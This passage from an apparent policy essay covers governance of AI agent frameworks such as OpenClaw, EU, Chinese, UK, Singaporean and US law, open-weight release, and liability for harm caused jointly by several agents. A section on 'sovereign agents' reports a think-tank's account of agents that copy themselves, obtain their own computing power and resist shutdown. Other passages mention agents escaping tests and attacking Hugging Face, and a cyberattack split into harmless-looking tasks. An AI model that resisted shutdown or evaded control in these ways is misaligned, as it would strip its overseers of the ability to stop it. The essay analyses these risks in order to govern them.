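Reviewers of OpenClaw 2.0 found that its sandbox for untrusted code is off by default and that it stores passwords and API keys unencrypted on disk. Several people can now share a session, but no network or file-system barrier separates them. Early in the year, a maintainer had warned that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for people who couldn't use a command line. Version 2.0 is easier to install, so more of those people will now use it.

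If 100,000 people install the framework and 10% of them ever change a security setting, turning the sandbox on by default would cut the number running without it from at least 90,000 to at most 10,000. The maintainers can make this change by themselves, and anyone who wants the old behaviour can still turn the sandbox off. But some tasks will fail until the user grants access, and if that happens often, users will look up how to disable the sandbox entirely. They would probably leave it on longer if it asked for access to one folder at a time instead of blocking everything.

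The maintainers also decide which contributions enter the code, and agents have made this harder by producing contributions faster than people can check them. Maintainers with 20 hours a week can review 40 contributions at half an hour each. If agents raise the number submitted each week to 200, the maintainers have to cut each review to six minutes or leave most contributions waiting.

In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) audited 50 GitHub repositories to see how projects handle contributions made through AI agents. Many had files that help agents navigate the code, and some had scattered rules on AI use. None had a project-wide system that set out which changes are risky, what evidence each kind of change needs, which person answers for it and when a maintainer must approve it.

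They propose putting these rules in a file in the repository. The contributor's agent reads the file and prepares a package with a risk label, test results and a list of missing evidence. A person confirms the package, then a maintainer checks it and makes the final decision. In a trial with 15 reviewers, those who had such packages identified the exact risk label in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 for those who did not. A second group of 15 people used agents to prepare 45 packages, of which 41 passed a strict check of their structure.

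The trial was small, and Gao and colleagues were testing their own design. The trial also measured whether reviewers could identify a contribution's status under the rules, which is easier than noticing a hidden flaw. A malicious contributor could attach convincing test results to a harmful change. The method seems useful for sorting honest contributions, so that maintainers have more than six minutes to review the ones that touch passwords or payments.

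Registries need a similar division of effort. ClawHub's scans missed some malicious skills, so a registry would struggle to meet a duty to screen out every one. It could more easily promise to suspend a skill within, say, 24 hours of a credible report and to let the publisher appeal.

Flaws in the framework itself need coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately, the maintainers confirm it and write a fix, users get the new version with a warning, and the details come out later. This is harder with open-source code because the fix is public as soon as it enters the repository, and an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. If a third of the remaining users update each week, about 20% are still exposed after four weeks, or 20,000 of the 100,000. Forks may take longer because someone has to port the fix to them. Maintainers can warn the largest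 forks shortly before the release, but telling more people makes a leak more likely.

Someone who finds a flaw also needs somebody to report it to. When a project is one person's hobby, a report can sit unread while the maintainer is on holiday. A foundation can monitor an address for reports and have several people who can publish a fix. European law now also gives such bodies their own role.

### The EU's open-source steward

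The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. Free software can count as commercial, for example if its developer gives it away to earn money from a related service. The act does not cover volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose.

The act recognises a role between the volunteer and the seller, called an open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability. The OpenClaw Foundation probably fits, since it maintains one product and companies such as Tencent have announced services based on it. If the foundation began to sell OpenClaw itself, it would probably become a manufacturer for the version it sold.

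| | Manufacturer of a product that contains OpenClaw | Steward | Individual contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Must meet the act's requirements, check the components it uses and fix vulnerabilities during a support period | Must document a policy that fosters secure development and the handling of vulnerabilities, and cooperate with authorities | No duties |
| Reporting | Must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Must report as far as it is involved in development, or where a severe incident hits the systems it provides for development | No duties |
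| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No fines, though an authority can require corrections | None |

The act entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report problems, giving an early warning within 24 hours of learning of one and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Stewards' duties, including reporting, appear to begin then too, because the article on stewards isn't among those that started early.

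The light treatment makes sense for bodies that earn nothing from the software, because a heavy fine could lead a foundation to shut down and leave users with no one to fix the software. The act also gives some duties to the companies that profit. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must tell whoever maintains it and, if the manufacturer writes a fix, share the relevant code.

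A steward can comply with the act by adopting a policy that changes little. The act requires it to foster secure development, but a foundation could document a decent procedure for handling flaws while its software still ships with the sandbox off. A company selling the same software would have to supply it with a secure default configuration, except for some products tailored to business customers. The act is also limited to cybersecurity, and an agent that opens a dating profile for its owner may be working as designed, with no vulnerability to report.

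### What the AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act addresses the behaviour of AI systems more directly, but it exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, engage in prohibited practices or have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Systems that rank job applicants are high-risk, so an employer who uses OpenClaw for this can't rely on its open-source licence for an exemption, whatever the foundation intended the software for.

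A separate exemption covers general-purpose models with open weights. Their developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies building on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones. These exemptions also exclude components that a developer charges for or otherwise monetises, although offering a component on a public repository doesn't by itself count as monetising it.

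The act also places no deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. So if a private user runs unmodified OpenClaw with an open-weight model at home, neither EU act imposes much of a duty on anyone for what the agent does. The user is still subject to criminal law and claims for damage, which help a victim who can find the user but do little to prevent the damage.

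### China's restrictions on users

In March 2026 Chinese authorities moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, including on office computers. They cited its heavy energy use and security concerns such as data leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. Regulators also warned of the risks of using it more generally.

These restrictions need no cooperation from a foundation abroad, and the state already has authority over the organisations they apply to. They also cover places where one misled agent could expose a lot of confidential data. But they don't fix the software, and they leave most private users and companies free to run it. In the same period, several local governments announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. The state can both restrict and promote the software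 if it regards its own offices as the wrong place to experiment. It is unknown whether the restrictions prevented any incidents.

### The case for openness

Anyone can inspect an open framework. Outside critics of OpenClaw 2.0, for example, could establish without waiting for the developers to admit it that the software stored passwords unencrypted. With a closed product, customers might have learned this only after a theft.

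Users can also fix the flaws they find. If the foundation never turns the sandbox on by default, a company can turn it on in its own copy and offer that copy to others. NanoClaw, a competing framework, makes isolation central to how agents run and appeals to businesses that want stricter isolation than OpenClaw provides. Such competition can put pressure on a project that no regulator oversees.

The argument also applies to models. NTIA, a US government agency, studied open-weight models before the current generation of agents and credited these models with diversifying the field. According to Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping*, a large coalition of technology companies argued in a July 2026 open letter that powerful open-weight models are essential for competition, innovation and cybersecurity. Defenders who run a model on their own servers can study an attack without sending confidential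 logs to a vendor, and no vendor can cut them off midway.

Agents running on closed models have also caused incidents. The ones that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own models and computers. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, which calls for stricter rules for open models, concedes that some of the most disturbing incidents came from agents on closed ones. It concludes that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights.

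### The case against openness

Anyone who can repair an open-source framework can also remove its safeguards, such as the checkpoint for large payments. NTIA's *Public Safety* points out that direct access to a model's weights lets people strip out safety features. People sometimes get around the safeguards of closed models too, but the provider can notice the abuse, close the account and improve the safeguard for everyone at once.

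Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarises five US government reports on Chinese open-weight models (CNAS, 2026). One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This shows that the DeepSeek model's safeguards were weak. A closed model could have weak safeguards too, but a developer who publishes the weights can't strengthen the safeguards in copies that people have already downloaded.

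The most serious objection to openness is that nobody can undo a release, so mistakes are permanent. Withholding a model is reversible, because the developer can release it later if it turns out to be harmless. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes tiers of release, in which developers share more capable models once they have demonstrated safety in the relevant context and restrict access where there is a credible threat of misuse.

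Tiers make more sense for models than for frameworks. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, so withholding one keeps it from most people for a while. A competent programmer can write a basic agent loop in an afternoon. Withholding OpenClaw would have deprived people of its convenience and many integrations, but it would hardly have kept agents from a determined criminal. For frameworks, the benefits of inspection and repair probably outweigh the risk, provided the defaults are safe. The balance is much less clear for the weights of the most capable models, and it depends on how much harm an agent could do if no one could stop it.

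### Agents that nobody can switch off

In November 2026 CNAS published a report by Ben Hayum on what he calls sovereign agents. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) describes the concern as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, Hayum distinguishes them from "persistent" agents, his term for those that broke out of tests in the summer. A sovereign agent could obtain its own computing power, copy itself across networks and resist shutdown.

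Such an agent could arise without malice. Hayum expects that this could happen if someone tells the agent to survive, if its task is so long or difficult that it never ends, or if it concludes that continuing to exist is the best way to complete its task. He fears that a resilient and untraceable population of such agents would mean an irreversible loss of control.

Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack never copied their weights out of OpenAI's infrastructure, so somebody could always have shut them down. The essay draws on *Self-Sovereign Agent*, which treats systems that can pay for and extend their own operation as an emerging prospect. Dawn Song, who co-wrote Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), and her co-authors name four properties of such systems: the agent decides what to do, pays for its own resources, can move between computing providers,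 and adapts its behaviour and tools. The developers of a platform called Conway claimed in February 2026 to have built an AI that covered its own running costs and reproduced. Hayum says the agents of that time were limited but have improved considerably since.

Open weights matter here because an agent can only move a model it has a copy of. If the model is downloadable, the agent needs only a computer to run it on, and no provider can stop it by closing an account. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora* reports that Hayum recommends limits on open-weight releases and wants the United States to promote them internationally. He also wants developers and deployers of sovereign agents to be liable, and laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payments. CNAS reports that China has announced draft export controls that could signal a retreat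 from open release.

*On the Loose* contains the strongest reply to Hayum's proposal on weights, though it appeared before his report. It argues that sovereign agents are inevitable because customers pay for the abilities these agents need, such as working alone for long periods. Its author has also met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release such agents. On this view, a ban on open models wouldn't prevent sovereign agents but might deprive everyone else of tools for defence.

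Even if some sovereign agents are inevitable, a ban could still help, because a society with a hundred of them is better off than one with a million, and a delay gives defenders time. Hyperdimensional itself expects their number to depend on how profitable they are, and on laws and institutions. Hayum accepts that prevention may fail and wants the United States to prepare for that. So the two disagree mainly about model weights, and much less about what to do once such agents are loose.

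The essay's most useful observation is that these agents must pay for their own computing power. Suppose a copy earns $20 a day, spends $16 on computing power and needs $100 to set up another copy. If hosting companies shut down each copy after an average of 50 days, it will have saved $200, enough for two new copies, and the population grows. If the average is 20 days, it will have saved $80, enough for only 0.8 of a copy, and the population shrinks.

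Lower income has an even larger effect. If identity checks at banks and online marketplaces cut earnings by 15%, the copy earns $17 a day and saves $1 of it, so in 50 days it saves only half the cost of a new copy. These figures are invented, and real agents wouldn't all earn the same. This works without an off switch, but hosting companies, banks and marketplaces have to apply the checks, and an agent will look for the ones that don't.

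The calculation fails if agents steal what they need. An agent running on a hijacked computer pays nothing for it, and fraud may bring in far more than $20 a day. The July attack showed that agents can break into a well-known technology company, so theft is realistic. In that case, ordinary computer security would do more to limit sovereign agents than checks on who rents a server.

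## Turning a measure into an enforceable duty

Hosting companies and banks won't look for agents that fund their own operation unless the search benefits them or the law requires it. Most other measures have the same weakness. The factory can limit its own agents, but only a rule that binds other companies can protect it from their agents.

Suppose the factory shares an industrial estate with a bakery and a printing works. Each company has an agent that starts extra equipment when electricity is cheap and may draw up to 40 kilowatts for it. The estate's supply line can carry 100 kilowatts of extra load. One night the price drops, and all three agents follow their owners' instructions and start equipment within seconds, bringing the extra load to 120 kilowatts. The line fails, and a food wholesaler next door loses $90,000 of frozen stock.

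### Five choices for the drafter

Anyone drafting a rule against such accidents has to decide whom it binds, what triggers the duty, what counts as proof of compliance, what companies must report, and what happens after a breach. The table compares two drafts for the estate.

| Choice | Draft that would miss the accident | Draft that could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Each deployer, for its own agent | The estate's operator for the total load, each deployer for obeying the operator's signal |
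| Trigger | An agent that can draw more than 50 kilowatts | Agents with different owners that can together overload the line |
| Proof | A separate test of each agent | A joint test, repeated after any change |
| Report | Damage from a malfunction | Any extra load above 90 kilowatts, whatever the cause |
| Breach | A small fine after damage | Disconnection at once, and a fine large enough to deter |

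The rule has to cover the operator because nobody else can measure the total load. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, recommends dividing responsibility by what each party can see. Model providers would document their models' known interactions with others and state where they haven't tested this, while system providers and deployers would test in the setting where the agents work. Nugteren works at Microsoft AI, which has an interest in how such duties are assigned. The open environments that Reid and colleagues describe have no operator, so a rule there can bind each deployer only for its own agent, for example by requiring the agent to wait a random time before it reacts to a price.

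Testing agents together gives better evidence than testing them separately, but nobody can test an agent with every partner it may meet. Nugteren suggests testing typical situations, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and partners with different objectives. Test results also go out of date. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a rule that suits a new software version better than an agent that changes a little each day through its memory. A drafter could make results expire after six months, so that the estate repeats the test even if nobody has noticed a change.

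Reports of near misses matter because a report of damage comes too late to save the frozen food. The fine has to outweigh the gain from cheating, as in the market experiment. If a controller that spaces out the start times costs $2,000 a year and inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to be at least $20,000.

### Thresholds that count one model at a time

The weaker draft fails mainly because its threshold for each agent ignores how many others share the line. If a line can carry *C* kilowatts of extra load and *N* agents share it, the safe limit for each agent is *C*/*N*. For a line that can carry 100 extra kilowatts, the limit is 50 kilowatts each for two agents, 33 for three and 10 for ten. A legal limit fixed at 50 kilowatts would therefore become unsafe once a third company's agent shared the line.

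The best-known thresholds in AI law are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a Californian law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. Training computation is a reasonable way to identify the most capable models, and the European Commission may also consider a model's autonomy, its tools and its number of users. But a million copies of a smaller model could trade with one another without crossing either threshold, because running more copies doesn't increase the computation used in training.

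*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists seven factors that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Several, such as network effects and destabilising dynamics, involve relations between agents, so a test of one model can't measure them.

In an experiment that Nugteren cites, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each produced vulnerable software in under 3% of cases alone, but the two combined did so in 43%. Nugteren says the failure came solely from the interaction. However, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* concerns people who combine models on purpose. It is good evidence that two models can pass separate tests and fail together, but weaker evidence that this happens by accident.

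Yousefi and colleagues, also cited by Nugteren, propose that a high degree of autonomy should make any system high-risk, whatever its purpose. Nugteren would also consider whether an agent acts without a prompt and which tools it can access. These criteria would cover more agents, but they still wouldn't help the estate, because each agent there was as autonomous before the third company arrived as afterwards.

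A rule could instead use the number of separately owned agents that share a resource, the number of counterparties the busiest agent deals with in a week, or the share of agents that run on the same model. It shouldn't rely on message counts alone, because the three agents on the estate never exchanged any messages. These three quantities are harder to measure than training compute and can change overnight. A single deployer usually can't see them, so the duty to count suits a platform or site operator better.

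### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The factory's purchasing agent isn't one of them. Nugteren points out that many agents fall outside the Act's stricter categories, even though together they may influence a decision that falls within them.

Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, linked agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose count as a single system. An employer therefore can't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into five agents that each look harmless. The single-system rule still leaves out agents that belong to different companies and share no such purpose.

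For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires providers to identify and analyse reasonably foreseeable risks. Nugteren argues that providers will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable as multi-agent deployments become normal. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Article 72(2) comes closest to a rule on networks, since it requires providers, where relevant, to analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems. But each provider studies only its own system's interactions, and the Act gives providers no mechanism for sharing their findings.

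These duties are law, but most of them don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Two other duties already apply. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50). Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, an agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to interact with a person. It doesn't have to disclose that it consulted other agents, for example when a shop's agent consults four others before refusing a customer a refund. Nugteren wants providers to disclose that too.

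Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by using the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which is more specific about agents than the Act. Nugteren reports that the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies developers must evaluate, and names interaction with other AI systems as a relevant capability. The Code's mitigations include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents.

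A developer can follow the Code faithfully and still miss the accident on the estate, because a collusion test measures whether a model tends to conspire, and none of the three agents did. Nugteren makes the same objection more generally, arguing that such tests measure a tendency in one model and can't detect dynamics that exist only between models.

### Reporting an incident with several causes

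*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, meaning incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to certain harms, including deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The reports go to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission issued draft guidelines in September 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but Nugteren still referred to a draft in mid-2026.

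Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the draft for assuming that an incident is a single event caused by one system. They cite an attacker who used Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and divided a cyberattack into tasks that each looked innocent. They argue that the draft would not clearly make the harm from the combined tasks reportable. They also object that users, researchers and whistleblowers have no structured way to report what they see.

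The criticism seems right about the draft but less so about the Act. The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad enough to cover a system that contributed to harm through another system. Fernández Ashman and colleagues call the guidelines legally binding, but such guidelines only explain how the Commission reads the law. A provider might therefore have to report a joint incident even if the guidelines never mention one, though many providers will consult only the guidelines and the template.

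The delay makes the dispute less urgent. Article 73 is separate from the chapter that defines high-risk systems, and its starting date seems to have stayed at 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems have moved to December 2027 and later. Until then, the duty probably has little practical effect, and the Commission has time to add incidents with several causes to the guidelines.

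The separate duty for systemic-risk models has no such delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines that match the Code of Practice. Developers have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

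Two days is rarely enough to find out which agent caused a failure. Nugteren cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to annotate the logs and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. The first report should therefore state what happened and which agents took part, and leave the cause for later.

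Authorities also need a way to combine the reports. Model developers report to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and Nugteren warns that no authority therefore receives all the information about an incident. If the three companies on the estate each sent in its own logs, one authority might read that a fan had started normally, and another that an oven had. A shared incident number would let the authorities match the reports. Nugteren also wants criteria for joint investigations and a way for outsiders to submit reports, because they may notice a pattern across companies that no single company can see.

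### Guidance in Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore has the more practical guidance. In May, IMDA, the country's digital regulator, updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), adding a list of multi-agent risks to the January version. These include agent sprawl, in which an organisation loses track of the agents it has created, as well as miscoordination, conflict, collusion and behaviour that tests of single agents don't predict. The update also counts a system's complexity and its use of agents run by outsiders as factors that raise its risk.

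IMDA's advice on identity and permissions is close to NIST's tenets. IMDA also asks organisations to keep a central list of their agents, and says an agent's authority should by default be non-transferable and never exceed that of the person who granted it. For OpenClaw, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles rather than one with unrestricted access, and having the system enforce human approval.

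Dayos, one of the companies IMDA describes, automates office work. It sorts IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. A drafter could use the same kind of trigger for a legal duty, based on the action rather than the model.

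Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Even voluntary guidance can matter in court, because a judge may be more willing to call a company careless if it ignored well-known official advice and its agent caused harm.

The UK paper has even less formal force. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications published jointly in March, says readers shouldn't take it as an indication of policy. But all four regulators agree that existing law applies to agents. In their hypothetical example, a retailer's assistant that recommends products, offers store credit, searches other shops' websites and handles refunds could fall under all four.

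The older law that the paper describes is therefore the binding part. The competition authority can decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law and fine it. On 9 March 2026 it issued guidance on using agents lawfully, according to TLT's *CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks*. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* says that traders should have people regularly review their agents' work and should correct an agent promptly when it breaks the rules.

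DRCF is less sure how to find the responsible party when several agents interact. Industry respondents told the regulators that monitoring every step would be impractical and asked them to focus on outcomes. That would suit the estate, where the total load matters more than each agent's plan. But a regulator that sees only the outcome may not know whom to order to change it. DRCF suggests that "transparency agents" might one day record dealings between systems, which would help only if companies gave them access.

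### Federal and state law in the United States

No federal statute appears to set duties specifically for AI agents, and Warner's bill on access to platforms hasn't passed. General laws still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and antitrust law covers companies that fix prices through software. Under federal law and the laws of nearly every state, an electronic agent can form a valid contract. If the factory's agent orders 4,000 filters by mistake, the factory can't escape the contract merely because no person read the order.

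States have gone further on the most capable models. Since January 2026, California has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Many small losses from interacting agents therefore wouldn't qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets developers of frontier models.

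Another Californian law may matter more to ordinary deployers. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or argue that someone else was at fault.

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | What it adds for interacting agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding on developers of systemic-risk models | Risk assessment and incident reports |
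| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance | Evaluation for collusion and miscoordination |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 26 and 72(2) | Law, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later | Analysis of interactions, mostly by each provider alone |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Law, with little practical effect before December 2027 | Reports of direct and indirect harm |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Agent identities, narrow authority, a list of multi-agent risks |
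| UK regulators' paper | Discussion paper about binding laws | Analysis of collusion and of unclear responsibility |
| California's frontier law | Binding on large developers | Incident reports, but no count of agents or links |

### Who pays when several agents cause one harm

Courts can easily assign responsibility when one company runs one agent. In the Air Canada case that DRCF mentions, the airline was held responsible for its chatbot's bad advice to a passenger. The wholesaler on the estate has a harder case, because three companies' agents jointly caused its $90,000 loss.

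Under fault-based liability, the wholesaler has to show that somebody's carelessness caused the loss. If the factory ignored a warning from its agent's vendor to space out its start times, it probably has to pay, because the load would have been 80 kilowatts without the factory's 40 and the line would have held. If nobody received a warning, a court may find that nobody was careless, and the wholesaler bears the loss.

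Under strict liability, a company that caused the loss is liable even if it wasn't careless. The law must then specify whether the wholesaler can claim the whole sum from any one company (joint and several liability) or only that company's share. The choice matters when one of the companies can't pay or can't be identified.

| Situation | Fault-based | Strict, whole sum from any company | Strict, separate shares |
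|---|---|---|---|
| The factory ignored a warning | Factory pays $90,000 | Each company ends up paying $30,000 | Each pays $30,000 |
| Nobody was careless | Wholesaler bears $90,000 | Each company ends up paying $30,000 | Each pays $30,000 |
| Nobody was careless, and the printing works is bankrupt | Wholesaler bears $90,000 | Factory and bakery end up paying $45,000 each | Wholesaler bears $30,000 |

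A fourth company would make causation harder to prove. Four agents draw 160 kilowatts, and removing any one would still leave a load of 120 kilowatts. Each company can correctly say that the line would have failed even without its agent. Courts can deal with such cases, but their methods differ between countries. A statute could settle the matter by treating every agent that added to the overload as a cause.

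Strict liability compensates the wholesaler, but it may not prevent the accident. If the line has a 5% chance of failing each year, the expected loss is $4,500. One $2,000 controller would prevent the failure by delaying a single agent, which brings the load down to 80. Yet each company's share of the expected loss is only $1,500, so none gains by buying the controller alone. If the estate's operator were liable for the full amount, it would buy the controller and could charge each tenant $667. This is a reason to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, although in an open environment there is often no such party.

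From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive applies strict product liability to software, including AI. It wouldn't help the wholesaler, because only natural persons can claim. It also makes manufacturers of defective products liable, not the companies that use them. A customer made ill by the thawed food might have a claim, but would first have to show that one of the agents was defective, even though each had worked as designed.

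### Insurance and purchasing conditions

An insurer can impose a safety measure faster than a legislature can. It may offer the factory a lower premium for using a sandbox and a spending ceiling, or refuse to pay a claim if the factory switched them off. It also learns what goes wrong across many customers, and that record could later inform a legal rule.

Networks of agents threaten this model because they can make many customers lose money at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. The insurer expects to pay $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $2 million in fewer than one year out of 500. If all 1,000 companies use the same framework and a single flaw can hit them together, the average is the same, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes $100 million.

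The insurers Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley are already seeking to exclude liabilities that stem from AI's systemic risks, according to Fernández Ashman and colleagues. Insurance may therefore work well for a purchasing agent's ordinary mistakes but fail for correlated harm, unless insurers cap each payout or a government covers the largest losses.

A buyer can also write the duty into its purchase contract. IMDA advises organisations to ask vendors for a separate identity token for each agent, access keys with narrow permissions, and logs of tool calls. If the vendor can't supply them, the buyer should choose another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data. The drug company MSD goes further and, by default, lets agents that come with outside software work only within that software, because vendors may not have tested them across several platforms.

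Nugteren wants the EU to publish contract templates that cover agent identification, safeguards for coordination, and logging, since deployers have no standard way to ask for these. Templates would help a company the size of the factory, which can't employ a lawyer for every tool. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so the factory can require its own vendor to space out start times but not the bakery's vendor. A landlord could put the condition in every lease, and a government could put it in its own tenders, where suppliers have more reason to accept it.

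### Acting now or gathering evidence first

The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, announced on 2 September 2026, sets out five areas for action.

- Identify agents through standard IDs and model registries.
- Evaluate how agents behave together, including under conflict, collusion and hostile influence.
- Monitor them continuously, with automated containment that works at their speed.
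- Report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Use liability, insurance and procurement standards as incentives for responsible behaviour.

The memo grew out of a workshop with 40 experts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), so it is based more on informed opinion than on test results. Tech Policy Press's *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* also calls for registries, IDs and central incident reporting.

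Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* advises policymakers to be more patient and gather evidence before they prescribe rules. It argues that nobody knows enough yet about how people will use agents or what the effects will be. To gather that evidence, it recommends above all sandboxes and testbeds where companies try new systems under a regulator's supervision. It lists 12 main research questions and 45 narrower ones.

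Both organisations want sandboxes, but they differ on how much to build before the results are in. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants containment, reporting and incentives in place as agents spread, while the Partnership on AI would hold off on prescriptive rules until research can support them. The Partnership bases its argument partly on the claim that poor reliability and security had held back widespread adoption, which gave policymakers time. This argument became less convincing after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

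The case for waiting is still strong for numerical limits and automated shutdowns. Nobody has established how many contacts an agent can safely have, and a containment system that misreads a busy trading day as an attack could halt hundreds of honest businesses. The case is much weaker for incident reporting, because reports provide evidence, and a sandbox can't reproduce every combination of agents that companies have already connected. If a reporting duty turns out to be unnecessary, companies will have done some needless paperwork.

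On the estate, the operator could start recording every load above 90 kilowatts tomorrow. After a few months it would know how often the three agents come close to overloading the line, and whether it needs a firm limit or only a short random delay.

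## Coordinating on open frameworks across countries

People in many countries run the same OpenClaw code under different laws, so no government can write one rule for all of them the way the operator of the industrial estate can for everyone who shares its supply line. China's restrictions on OpenClaw applied to its own agencies, state companies and banks. They did not apply to a user in Brazil whose agent sends messages to a Chinese supplier.

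The earlier arithmetic on spreading instructions shows what this costs. Suppose each compromised agent passes a harmful instruction to 1.8 others on average, and a country with a quarter of the world's agents makes all of its own immune. If agents deal with one another regardless of borders, each case now causes 1.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.35 new ones, so the instruction still spreads. It dies out only if more than 1 − 1/1.8, or about 44%, of all agents are immune. A second country of the same size would be enough. (Agents probably deal more with others in their own country, which helps a country that acts alone. But no measure makes agents fully immune, so the share needed is higher than 44%.)

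A national rule can reach foreign users if it changes the framework's main version. If European pressure led OpenClaw's maintainers to turn the sandbox on by default, most users elsewhere would get the same default, because maintaining a separate European edition would be extra work. But maintainers can ignore a country where they have no office and no income.

### What countries could agree on

Countries could agree on shared technical standards, warnings about flaws and incidents, common tests, or binding limits on what people may build or run.

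| Agreement | What a country or its developers must disclose | How others could check | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | The full specification and any patents that cover it | Run the same test programs against each product | A rival's companies wrote the standard |
| Warnings | The affected versions, what happened and how to fix it | Compare the warnings with what victims and researchers report later | Its spies may want to use the flaw, or the incident is embarrassing |
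| Common tests | The method, the exact version tested and the scores | Repeat the test on the same version | The tests may reveal its own hacking skills, or make its companies look bad |
| Binding limits | Who runs which systems, and on what computers | Inspections, and records of chips and data centres | A rival may cheat, and its own companies may lose a lead |

Open code makes most of this coordination easier. Chinese and American laboratories can download the same version of OpenClaw, confirm that the hashes match and run the same test without asking permission. Binding limits are the exception, because nobody has a list of the people who run the software.

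### Standards and the lesson of the internet

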